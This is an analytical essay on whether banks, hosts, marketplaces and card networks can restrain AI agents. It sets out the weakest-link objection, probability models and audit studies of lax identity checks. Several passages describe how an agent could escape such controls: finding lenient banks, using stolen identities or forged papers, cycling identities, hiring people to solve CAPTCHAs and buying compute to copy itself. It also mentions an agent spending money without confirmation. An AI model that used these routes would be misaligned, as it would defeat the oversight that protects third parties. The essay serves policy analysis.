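# When one lenient bank, host or marketplace is enough: how far gatekeepers can restrain AI agents

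## What does it mean that one lenient counterparty is enough?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions beyond the conversation with its user, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, and from conventional programs, which run a procedure specified in advance. An agent also deals with airlines, shops and other people, and it can work from open-ended instructions. OpenAI's Operator, an early agent, used a web browser to compare products and order them.

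An agent that acts in the economy needs an account to hold money, a payment processor to collect it, and computers to run on, which the agent or its operator will usually rent from a cloud provider or web host. To sell something or hire a person, it needs a marketplace that will list it. Each party it deals with is a counterparty, and a counterparty that can keep a customer out of some activity by refusing to deal with them is a gatekeeper. Gatekeepers that provide the same service form a layer, such as all the banks that could open the account or all the hosts that could rent out the server.

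Some writers expect gatekeepers to limit what agents can do, since even a very capable agent can do little if nobody will serve it. The weakest-link objection is that refusals achieve little unless nearly every gatekeeper of a given kind refuses, because an agent needs only one lenient counterparty. A lenient counterparty is a gatekeeper that serves customers whom most others turn away. It may be lenient by policy, through carelessness, or because the law where it operates requires little of it. A restriction's coverage is the share of gatekeepers of one kind that apply it in practice, and much of the dispute is about how high coverage has to be.

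Peter Denton's article on the Bank of England's staff blog, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), gives three examples of what an agent might do with money. It could hire people to do tasks it cannot, as GPT-4 did in 2023 when it got a worker on the site Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep software out. It could buy computing power to copy itself. It could pay for social media advertising to change what people think of AI.

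### Agents with and without someone behind them

A delegated agent acts for an identified person or firm and uses that customer's accounts. Denton mentions a *Washington Post* journalist whose Operator agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including delivery and tip, without asking for confirmation. The agent had overstepped, but a known person was behind the order. An unsponsored agent seeks services with no identified person or firm answering for it. Its operator may be hiding, or may have lost control of it while it still had money to spend.

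AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues point out, so an agent has no legal identity of its own for a bank to check. They propose identity binding, which means authenticating a person or firm and then linking that identity to the agent or its actions, much as number plates do for cars. The identity need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only to those with authority to ask, for instance in a legal case.

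Part of this machinery exists in know-your-customer rules, which require banks to establish who their customers are and how risky they are. A payment that an agent makes from its user's account is therefore attributable to the user by default. Some other online services know their customers only by a pseudonym. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents, and the European Union's AI Act classifies systems by risk without assigning responsibility when a delegated agent acts outside its mandate. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) attributes a related difficulty to financial infrastructure being designed for identifiable legal persons and regulated intermediaries. Electronic trading still fit that design because the parties were firms, brokers and account holders.

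A gatekeeper may struggle to tell the two kinds of agent apart, because an unsponsored agent that uses a stolen identity, or pays to use someone's name, looks like a delegated one. Only gatekeepers that check identity well enough to notice can therefore enforce a rule against unsponsored agents.

### Capability and power

The hopeful view rests on a distinction between intelligence and the ability to get things done. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, presented the best-known version in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argued that AI's effects should be judged by its power, "the ability to modify one's environment", and that intelligence is a poor guide to power. They later restated the argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describing a long causal chain between an advance in AI capability and any effect on society.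 Benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, and companies, institutions and governments can intervene at many points in deployment. They write that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to the systems, so that an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Applied to banking, this means that even a more intelligent agent needs a bank to open an account for it.

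The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reaches a similar position from human examples in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He argues that power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, and heads of government are rarely the best abstract reasoners in their countries. A reader replied that thousands of near-identical copies of a very capable model pursuing the same goals might find ways to achieve them that people could neither prevent nor detect. Patel's examples concern individuals, so they don't answer this objection, and they don't show that institutions will refuse to serve AI agents. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", which implies that banks would serve them.

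The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, challenges the idea of external limits more directly in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group accepts that comparisons of intelligence are murky between similar minds, but argues that they matter a great deal when the gap is very large. It also expects that a laboratory with superintelligent AI could use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. If that is right, a gatekeeper's willingness to refuse depends partly on the agent's capability, and the two are less separate than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

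### Finance as a chokepoint

Denton, who works in the Bank's Payments Operations Division but gives his own views in the article, turns the general hope into a specific proposal. He begins with attempts to control AI through the chips that developers need to train large models. Chips suit this purpose because their use can be detected and measured, a government can exclude buyers, and few firms supply them. But controlling training does not control what people later do with a finished model, which can become much more capable when it gains access to tools. Money is one such tool, and by the time he wrote, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had all announced plans to build payments into the work of AI agents.

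Denton argues that finance shares the useful properties of chips. Financial activity can be measured and detected, and it runs through a concentrated set of institutions that can exclude a customer. Governments already use this when they require banks, card networks and exchanges to watch for and block money laundering or sanctions violations. The same institutions could require agent-controlled wallets to be registered, cap an agent's spending, flag unusual payments, or prepare in advance to deny service in dangerous situations. People would keep their present freedom over their own money, in what he calls a two-tiered system. Withdrawing access could then work as a "kill switch", and the authorities could relax the rules if fears about agents proved overblown.

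He anticipates the reply that agents could use cryptocurrency. Most meaningful economic activity, including procurement and hiring, still touches the regulated financial system, he says, so controls can still be applied where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. He also expects exchanges and the issuers of stablecoins (digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency) to become chokepoints over time, though he does not dismiss crypto's potential for decentralisation. Enforcement "need not be perfect", he says, but it must be centralised enough to create adequate friction against unwanted behaviour. He does not say how much friction is adequate, or how many institutions could stay outside the arrangement before it stopped working.

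The idea of a chokepoint comes from political science. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) set out to explain how the United States could penalise foreign firms for trading with Iran even when those firms had no presence in America. They argue that new members of an economic network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, because a service is worth more to each user when many others use it, and because firms save money by routing their business through one central body. Over time a few hubs carry most of the traffic, and a rival has to persuade many users to leave together.

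SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks send one another payment instructions, is their main example. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that a New York competitor was building. They wanted a cheaper replacement for telegrams and telex, and had no plan to create an instrument of state power. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

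A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the government needs legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that permit the action. Where hubs lie in several countries, those countries have to act together. Farrell and Newman therefore expected the United States and its allies to be able to both watch and exclude in financial messaging. In internet communications, they expected the United States to be able only to watch, because it had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be cut off.

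According to a footnote in the same article, markets with many suppliers and no need for shared network infrastructure are unlikely to behave in this way. AI agents depend on both kinds of market. Many firms rent out servers and many banks open accounts, so these look like ordinary markets. But a bank also relies on upstream providers, the firms or networks that a gatekeeper itself depends on, such as a card network or a larger bank, and there are far fewer of those. Denton's case is strongest if the upstream providers exercise the control and weaker if it depends on thousands of separate decisions by banks.

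Narayanan and Kapoor also believe in external limits, but they distrust relying on a single chokepoint. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, published in May 2026, they call attempts to stop the spread of AI capabilities brittle for this reason, and they prefer defences spread across society. They are criticising restrictions on releasing AI models and do not discuss payments. They also concede that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption, so the friction that delays a hospital or a law firm may not delay someone who ignores the usual procedures.

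### The objection in four premises

The weakest-link objection has the same structure as an argument the AI Futures Project makes about AI adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to cautious institutions, such as hospitals that were slow to take up predictive software. The AI Futures Project replied that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that doctors had begun to use ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals. (How many did so for serious purposes is disputed. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it in clinical decisions, while AI as Normal Technology cites a survey in which about 12% had sought a chatbot's second opinion on a diagnosis.) On the same reasoning, how cautious the typical bank is matters less than how lenient the most lenient bank is.

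Stated in full, the objection runs:

1. An agent needs only one supplier of each kind of service.
2. Suppliers differ in strictness, so some will accept a customer whom others refuse.
3. A refusal by one supplier does not bind another.
4. An agent that meets a refusal can keep looking.

Refusals therefore keep an agent out only if nearly every supplier in at least one layer refuses. An agent that needs banking, hosting and a marketplace must find a lenient supplier of each, so gatekeepers can stop it by closing any one of the three. Even when refusals fail to keep an agent out, it might spend a month finding a lenient bank, pay high fees and lose its deposit, which Denton could fairly call friction.

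Each premise is a claim about how markets behave, and human customers whom most gatekeepers refuse have tested such claims for decades. Whether one supplier is enough depends on what it can reach. An account at a weak bank is little use if the bank cannot send money abroad, and most banks can do so only through a correspondent bank. A correspondent bank holds accounts for other banks and makes payments for them in its own currency or country. The history of correspondent banking therefore bears on the first premise.

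Tests show how gatekeepers differ in strictness by counting how many accept a customer they should question or refuse. The campaign against tax havens shows how strictness can change over time. Most havens gave up bank secrecy under pressure, but some did not.

One refusal may bind others through sanctions or card networks. Secondary sanctions penalise foreign firms for dealing with a sanctioned party even where their own law allows it, so one government's refusal becomes a risk for banks elsewhere. Card networks have similar power over acquiring banks, which enable merchants to take card payments. If this pressure works, the third premise fails wherever an authority can apply it, and a lenient bank may have to become stricter.

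The fourth premise concerns displacement, the movement of refused customers to gatekeepers that still accept them. Evidence of how quickly customers move, and what they lose along the way, comes from banned websites and marketplaces and from depositors who left tax havens when secrecy ended there. A simple probability model can be used to estimate how long the search for a willing gatekeeper should take at a given level of coverage. The historical evidence doesn't cover software, because all of these customers were people or firms with limited patience and staff. Software can fill in applications at any hour and in many copies at once, so its search could take much less effort, unless gatekeepers learn to recognise the copies and share what they know.

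## How strict must gatekeepers be before refusals hold?

Economists studied a version of this question long before AI agents existed. In a 1983 article, Jack Hirshleifer asked how a community's protection depends on its members' separate efforts. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells his main example, a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast, and once the sea gets over the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island. Everyone's protection therefore equals the smallest individual contribution, which Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to the article titled *From weakest-link to best-shot*, wrote as X = min xᵢ, where X is everyone's protection and xᵢ is person i's contribution.

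Protection can depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, the smallest effort or the largest. Varian illustrates all three cases with city walls in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. If many builders strengthen one wall, their efforts add up. If the wall varies in height, the defence depends on its lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

For AI agents, the minimum applies within a single layer, such as banking, where an agent needs only the most lenient firm to accept it. The maximum applies across several layers that an agent needs together, since the strictest layer can block it. The sum applies when every refusal takes some of the agent's time or money, because each strict bank then adds to the delay or expense.

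Brooks objects that a cautious islander could build a dyke around all of their own land, including the inland border, and stay dry whatever the neighbours did. Similarly, a bank that refuses an agent avoids any fraud the agent might have committed against it, but it can't protect third parties from what the agent does through another bank. The weakest-link case applies to this harm to third parties.

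The minimum is an extreme case. In the 1990s the economist Richard Cornes explored cases between the minimum and the sum, now known as weaker-link cases, in which effort above the lowest level still helps, but by less and less. Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, uses one to model how countries keep out foreign pests. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, cover the whole range with one family of formulas, which includes the harmonic mean. If nine banks score 0.9 for strictness on a scale from 0 to 1 and a tenth scores 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.82, their minimum is 0.1 and their harmonic mean is 0.5. Raising the nine strict banks to 1 lifts the harmonic mean only to 0.53, while raising the lenient bank to 0.2 lifts it to 0.67. Banking probably works like this when the lenient bank is slow, expensive or hard to find.

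### Why strict gatekeepers may relax

Varian mainly studies how much effort each party will choose to make. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort, so the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone. Adding more parties changes nothing if they are all identical, but if their costs differ, reliability falls as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include a party with very high costs.

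The law can change these incentives, but the form of the penalty matters. Varian finds that strict liability, under which one party pays for the other's losses however careful it was, does not generally produce the right level of effort here. A party that expects full compensation has little reason to take care, and in the weakest-link case every party must take care. A negligence rule works better, because a court sets a standard of care and only parties that fell short of it pay. Know-your-customer rules that penalise banks for inadequate checks are close to a negligence rule, but they bind only the banks that a regulator can reach.

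Laboratory evidence on cooperation is mixed. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected people to leave the work to others least often in weakest-link games and most often in best-shot games, where the largest effort counts, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. But their participants moved one after another. In Varian's model, parties who can see earlier moves settle on the highest effort that all of them are willing to make, while parties who choose simultaneously can get stuck at any lower level, including zero. Cornes and Hartley report that experiments have not supported the assumption that people will settle on the best of the possible outcomes. Banks that can't observe one another's checks may be in the same position as parties who choose simultaneously.

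### Acceptance by mistake

A gatekeeper can also be lenient without meaning to be. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member will act only if they believe the action would do more good than harm, but their estimates contain random errors. If the action is in fact harmful, one overoptimistic member is enough for it to happen. This is the unilateralist's curse. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who introduced a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not.

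In the model, if an action has a true value of −1 and people's estimates of it have errors with a standard deviation of 1, one person would wrongly approve it about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one approves rises to about 50%, even though all four mean well and none is biased. In the same way, a group of banks could let in a harmful agent even if each made its own conscientious assessment.

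Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should set a higher standard for acting when more others could act. In one version of the model, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, but the best threshold rises to 0.54 when two people can act and 1 when four can. Alternatively, the group could follow a majority vote or defer to existing law. For banking, an important drawback of deferring to national law is that it recreates the problem between countries, since the country with the most favourable view of the action is the most likely to permit it.

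The curse also works in reverse when any one member can block an action. A single mistake by a card network that every seller needs could exclude a harmless agent. And the lone dissenter is sometimes right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, emphasises the original authors' concession that history doesn't clearly support a general rule against acting alone. An agent that most banks refuse may deserve an account, but its chance of finding a willing bank is calculated the same way whether or not it does.

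### The chance of at least one acceptance

Suppose that an agent applies to n gatekeepers in one layer, that each accepts it with probability p, and that their decisions are independent. Each refuses with probability 1 − p, so all n refuse with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one accepts is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Bostrom and colleagues derive the same expression, with p as the chance that one person wrongly approves a harmful action.

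If p is 1%, for example, each gatekeeper refuses the agent 99 times in 100. The agent's chance of finding one that accepts passes 50% with 69 gatekeepers, reaches 63% with 100, and is over 99% with 500.

Suppose there are 5,000 banks and a regulator wants to keep the chance that at least one accepts the agent below 5%. Each bank's probability of accepting it must then be at most about 1 in 100,000. The figure of 5,000 is illustrative but realistic. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, based its results for the second quarter of 2026 on reports from 4,238 institutions. Researchers testing real gatekeepers have found much higher acceptance rates than 1 in 100,000.

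A probability p of 1% can describe two situations. Every bank might have a 1% chance of wrongly accepting an applicant, or 1% of banks might accept everybody while the rest accept nobody, which is 99% coverage in the plainest sense. An agent that picks banks at random is about as likely to be accepted in either situation. But if it can learn from a forum or a broker which banks are lenient, it needs only one application in the second situation, however many banks there are.

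Real gatekeepers will also differ in strictness. Imagine 99 banks that each accept the agent with probability 0.1% and one that accepts it with probability 50%. The agent's chance of getting an account somewhere is about 55%. If the 99 strict banks become perfect, the chance drops only to 50%. If the lenient bank instead cuts its probability to 0.1%, the chance drops to under 10%. A regulator with limited staff would do better to work on the lenient bank, provided the regulator can identify that bank and has authority over it.

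### When an application can end the search

So far we have assumed that a refused agent loses nothing and can apply elsewhere. In practice, a bank might report the agent or freeze money it has already deposited. Let a be the probability that a bank accepts the agent on a given approach, and d the probability that the approach leads to someone identifying the agent and stopping it for good. Otherwise, the bank refuses and the agent tries the next one.

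Write S for the agent's chance of eventual success. It succeeds at once with probability a, and with probability 1 − a − d it is back where it started, so S = a + (1 − a − d)S. Solving for S gives:

S = a / (a + d)

If a is 1%, for illustration, and the supply of banks is unlimited, the agent is certain to succeed when d is zero. Its chance of success falls to 50% when d is also 1%, and to 9% when d is 10%. The formula no longer includes the number of banks, because a longer list barely helps an agent that someone will probably stop before it gets far.

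This makes the regulator's task much easier. To hold the agent's chance to 5%, d has to be 19 times a. A banking system that wrongly accepts 1% of approaches could meet that standard by identifying and stopping the applicant in 19% of them. That is demanding, but far less so than an error rate of 1 in 100,000.

Stopping an agent for good is a strong condition, however. If the agent loses only the identity it was using, it can start again under another. With a = 1% and d = 10%, each identity has a 9% chance of success, and an agent with ten identities has about a 61% chance of succeeding with at least one. Detection remains effective only if gatekeepers can link the new identity to the old one, or if identities are expensive.

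Even an undetected agent may stop applying because of the cost. At p = 1% it needs 100 applications on average, so if each costs $50 in fees and forged papers, it should expect to spend $5,000. At p = 0.1% it should expect to spend $50,000. In Varian's model of an adversary who spends effort to make a system fail, the adversary gives up if its ratio of costs to potential gain is higher than the defender's, and the defender then needs to do only enough to keep it away. If the adversary's ratio is lower, the defender has to make its maximum effort. The same refusals could therefore discourage a petty fraudster but have little effect on an agent with a large budget and a valuable goal.

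### Shared blacklists

Gatekeepers who share information no longer decide independently. Suppose there are 500 banks, each with a 1% chance of accepting an unwanted agent (p = 1%), and a shared blacklist names 80% of the agents they want to exclude. If every bank uses the list, none of the named agents can open an account. Almost all of the other 20% still find a bank that accepts them, so about 20% of all unwanted agents get an account, compared with over 99% without the list. Adding more banks makes almost no difference as long as the new ones also use the list.

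The gain disappears quickly if some banks ignore the list. If ten banks ignore it but are otherwise as strict as the rest, the share of unwanted agents that find an account rises from 20% to about 28%. With 100 such banks, the share is 71%. A single bank that ignores the list and accepts every applicant raises it to 100%.

Linked refusals have been measured in hiring. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4 million job applications to 156 employers that all used screening software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the company reused their results for any other application within 330 days. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the software advised against 4% every time, which is more than independent decisions would produce. The paper also reanalyses an earlier experiment in which researchers sent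 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Those firms had no common screening system, and the share of applicants that all of them turned down was close to what independent decisions would produce.

Even so, the shared software did not shut anyone out. When the team had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant passed at least 52. To bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, an applicant had to apply for 25 positions, whereas ten would have been enough if the models had decided independently. These figures don't apply directly to banking, because the models recommended 58% of applicants on average and nobody had designed them to exclude particular people. A blacklist of named customers would probably make refusals much more correlated.

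*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which every company uses the same screening system and criteria, so each applicant gets interviews everywhere or nowhere. If 500 banks shared one identity-checking system, then at p = 1% the agent's chance of opening an account at any of them would be 1% instead of over 99%. But a forged passport that fooled the system would open an account at all 500.

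### When an agent needs several layers

An agent that wants to sell something online may need a host, a marketplace and a card network. If the outcomes in each layer are independent, its overall chance of success is the product of its chances in each. Engineers use the same rule for machines in which every part must work, known as series systems. Lecture notes from Auburn University give the example of a car trip on which all four tyres have to last, and contrast it with a parallel system, which works as long as one component does. For an agent, the layers are in series because it has to get through all of them, but the firms within each layer are in parallel because it needs only one to accept it.

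These inputs are again illustrative:

| Layer | Number of firms | Chance that each firm accepts | Chance that at least one accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 1,000 | 5% | almost 100% |
| Marketplaces | 20 | 5% | 64% |
| Card networks | 2 | 1% | 2% |

Multiplying the last column gives the agent about a 1.3% chance of success. It will certainly find a host and probably a marketplace, but it will almost always fail because there are only two card networks and both are strict.

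The effect of extra strictness depends heavily on which gatekeepers adopt it. If hosts halve their acceptance rate to 2.5%, an agent's overall chance of getting through doesn't change, since an agent with 1,000 hosts to try will still find one that accepts it. If marketplaces halve theirs, the overall chance falls to 0.8%. If the card networks halve theirs, it falls to 0.6%, and only two firms need to act. Denton's case for concentrating on finance depends on payments having few providers, as turned out to be true for spam sellers.

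The layers are probably not independent, though, because an agent with a convincing false identity will tend to do well in all of them. PTC's *Product Rule*, a page from an engineering software manual, makes the equivalent point about machines, which are more reliable than multiplication suggests when their parts in series tend to fail together. The agent's true chance is therefore above 1.3%, but it can't exceed 2%, its chance in the hardest layer. Multiplying causes only a small error here because one layer is much harder to pass than the others.

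Substitutes raise the agent's chances far more. Suppose ten other services will also collect payments for the agent, each accepting it with probability 5%. Its chance of getting paid somehow rises from 2% to 41%, and its overall chance from 1.3% to about 27%, even though neither card network has relaxed its rules. A layer is scarce only if nothing outside it does the same job. Whether cryptocurrency counts as a substitute depends on what the agent wants to buy and from whom. An agent may also be able to skip a layer, for example by selling from its own website instead of through a marketplace.

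### Firms, market share and scale

"90% of banks refuse" is ambiguous because banks vary so much in size. In the third quarter of 2025, the FDIC counted 4,379 insured institutions. Two of its categories, one of five international banks and one of 78 banks with over $1 billion in assets each, made up less than 2% of the institutions but held about 61% of the assets. Community banks were 90% of insured institutions at the end of that year, according to the FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile*.

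If only the 83 banks in those two categories refused agents, the refusals would cover a large share of the market (using assets as a rough measure) but very few banks. An agent willing to use any bank would still have nearly 4,300 to try. If only the community banks refused, 90% of banks would be covered, but the agent would still have more than 400 left, including the largest in the country.

Which measure matters depends on whether the agent just needs access to a service or needs to use it at scale. An agent that wants to hire one person to solve a CAPTCHA needs only access, and for that the formulas count firms, since an account at a tiny bank is still an account. An agent that wants to buy enough computing power to run thousands of copies of itself has to move a lot of money, and a small bank may be unable to handle it or may attract a regulator's attention by trying.

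Suppose ten lenient banks can each move $50,000 a month for the agent before anyone notices, for a total of $500,000. If nine of them become strict, the agent still has access to banking but can move only $50,000 a month. Each refusal therefore reduces the scale at which the agent can operate, as in Hirshleifer's sum, and refusals by large firms reduce it more than refusals by small ones. Similarly, an agent confined to a marketplace with 1% of the buyers can trade but can't reach most of its customers.

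However, refusals can change market shares. Customers whom other banks turn away will often pay high fees, which give the remaining lenient bank a reason to expand and the money to do it.

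## How many gatekeepers prove lenient when they are tested?

Firms are unlikely to answer honestly if asked whether they break the rules, so researchers have posed as customers, sent similar requests to thousands of firms, and counted how many asked for the documents they should. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman have run the largest of these tests, on sellers of shell companies and on banks.

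A shell company has no real business of its own, but it can legally hold a bank account or own a house. Most shell companies have lawful uses. But if nobody has recorded who controls one, police can trace a bribe to the company and no further. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, therefore requires governments to be able to find a company's real owner. More than 180 countries have committed to its standards. In practice, the job of checking who owns a company falls to company-formation firms, which file the paperwork for a fee, and this makes them gatekeepers.

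### Shopping for shell companies

For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent over 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. They found the firms through web searches. Nearly half were American, so they ran a separate experiment on most of those.

The emails came from 21 invented consultants who wanted to pay less tax, limit their liability and keep their affairs confidential. Each asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. Ordinary customers came from eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Sweden and New Zealand. Customers who posed a corruption risk came from countries such as Uzbekistan and Guinea and worked in government procurement. Customers who posed a terrorism risk were citizens of Lebanon, Pakistan, Yemen or Palestine and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. In other versions, an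 ordinary customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality, cited the FATF's rule, or mentioned penalties for breaking it. The researchers assigned the emails at random, so they could attribute differences in the answers to the emails.

To comply fully, a firm had to ask for a certified copy of a photo identity document, such as a notarised passport scan. Of all the firms' replies, 48% offered a company on weaker terms, and 22% asked for no identification at all. One firm had told the researchers in an earlier exchange about confidentiality that it took no information and so had none to give.

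The results outside the American experiment were as follows, as shares of all emails sent:

| Customer | No reply | Refused | Asked for certified ID | Asked for weaker ID | Asked for no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| Offered to pay extra | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% |
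| Cited the rule | 48.6% | 9.2% | 16.9% | 16.4% | 9.0% |
| Mentioned penalties | 49.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% | 19.3% | 7.6% |

Firms were supposed to examine risky customers more closely. They replied to the corruption-risk customer less often, but were just as likely to offer him a company without requiring identification. The terrorism-risk customer received fewer such offers, but would still have found one after about 18 emails on average. Findley and colleagues call this average the Dodgy Shopping Count. It is 1 divided by the share of emails that lead to an offer without identification, so a share of 5% gives a count of 20.

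### Tax havens and rich countries

Firms in tax havens were much stricter than firms in rich countries. A customer had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to find one that asked for no identification, compared with 12 in developing countries and eight in rich ones. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered to do without identification. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) report in *Anonymous shell companies*, a journal article from the same project, that 36.5% of emails to tax-haven firms led to a request for certified identification. The figure was about 14% in the rich countries of the OECD and just under 10% in developing countries. Allred and colleagues suggest that small havens responded to outside scrutiny, which threatened an industry they depended on.

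In the United States, which did not license these firms, 77% of emails got no reply. But over 40% of the firms that replied asked for no identification, and only ten of the 1,722 firms in the American experiment asked for a certified document. American specialist incorporation services were more lenient than firms in any other country except Kenya. Wyoming, Delaware and Nevada were among the most lenient states, and their firms were the most likely to sell to foreigners.

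Customers can often choose where to register a company, which matters for the weakest-link objection. If a Cayman firm asks for a notarised passport, the customer can write to a Delaware firm instead. Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* describes an American radio journalist who approached firms in Belize and Delaware in 2012. The Belize firm asked for identification, but the Delaware firm supplied a company without asking any questions.

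### Extra money and reminders of the law

Findley and colleagues conclude that a significant share of firms "can be bribed to flout international rules", because the share asking for certified identification fell from 18.9% to 14.2% when the customer offered to pay extra, a statistically significant drop. But the share asking for no identification also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, although this could have been chance, and more firms didn't reply. In total, firms' offers that fell short of the standard came to 25.1% for the ordinary customer and 23.6% for the one who offered more money. It seems more likely that some careful firms took the extra money as a warning and ignored the email than that the money persuaded firms to break the rules.

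Citing the rule barely changed how often firms made offers without identification. Mentioning penalties reduced such offers only slightly, and the drop could be due to chance. American firms responded more when the customer mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service enforced disclosure. The share asking for no identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6%.

These customers cited the international standard and then said that they would still like to avoid disclosure. A firm that reacted might have been responding to the information or to a customer who now sounded dishonest. A reminder alone might help, since a later survey found that about 70% of firms did not know the standard, according to Allred and colleagues. The experiment can't show what would happen if a regulator delivered the warning.

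Tax-haven firms reacted most to the customer's messages. When the customer mentioned penalties, the share that didn't reply rose from 35% to 45%, and requests for certified identification fell from 40% to 24%, probably because careful firms had stopped replying. When he appealed to their reputation as honest businesses, outright refusals rose from 6% to 14%. Firms in rich countries showed no significant reaction to any of these messages.

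### The repeat in 2020–21

Many governments tightened their rules on company ownership between the first and second rounds, with a burst of new laws in 2012–13. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the second round, of over 5,400 emails, with a database of written law in 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. By 2015 even the worst-scoring countries had stricter laws than most of the best-scoring countries had in 1990, and many tax havens had overtaken the large economies that had pressed them to reform.

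Firms' answers hardly changed:

| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for weaker ID | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no ID | 8.7% | 10% |

(These are the published percentages, which do not add up to exactly 100. They include American firms, which is why silence is more common than in the earlier table.)

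A customer needed to send about 11 emails to find an anonymous company in the first round and about ten in the second. Findley and colleagues warn against reading much into the difference, because they searched more thoroughly for firms the second time and the industry had changed. For example, Mossack Fonseca, the law firm at the centre of the Panama Papers leak, had closed. The comparison is better evidence that leniency had not fallen much than that it had risen.

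Jurisdictions with stricter laws in 2010 tended to have stricter firms in the first round, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation between them. The United States was the main exception, with firms far more lenient than its laws would suggest.

Findley and colleagues speculate that some later reforms addressed the wrong problem. Several governments set up public registers in which companies must name their real owners, but did not require proof. The British register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ living in "Heaven". The experiment counted requests for identity documents, so a new register would affect its results only if it also led firms to ask for them.

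### Asking banks for accounts

A shell company is of limited use without a bank account, and banks face much heavier regulation than company-formation firms. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether banks also screen customers more strictly than those firms in *Banking Bad?* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2025). Lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, so this time the researchers wrote on behalf of real shell companies that they had legally registered themselves.

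Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) describe the design in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, an earlier version of the study. They emailed about 5,000 banks from the membership list of the SWIFT messaging network, three times each. The innocuous companies came from Australia and New Zealand. Companies from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh signalled a risk of corruption, those from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles a tax haven, and a trust from Pakistan a risk of terrorist financing. Some emails also said that the owner would not disclose his identity. To vary how much a bank stood to gain, the emails gave the company's recent business as more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, all truthful figures based on one researcher's past projects.

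Banks were supposed to refuse or closely examine the riskier companies, and 116 scholars whom Findley and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected large differences. In the published article, banks responded only slightly to the risk associated with a company's country, and the prospect of more revenue had little effect on them. Findley and colleagues write in their summary of the article that banks "only marginally differentiated—if they differentiated at all" between high- and low-risk customers.

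In the 2021 version, the Pakistani trust and the owner who insisted on secrecy drew the clearest reactions. Both got fewer replies, more refusals and fewer offers of every kind, including offers that depended on proper identification. Banks seemed simply to accept or reject customers, although the rules called for asking risky customers more questions. Findley and colleagues attribute this to organisational scripts, the standard procedures that large institutions use to handle routine requests without much individual judgement.

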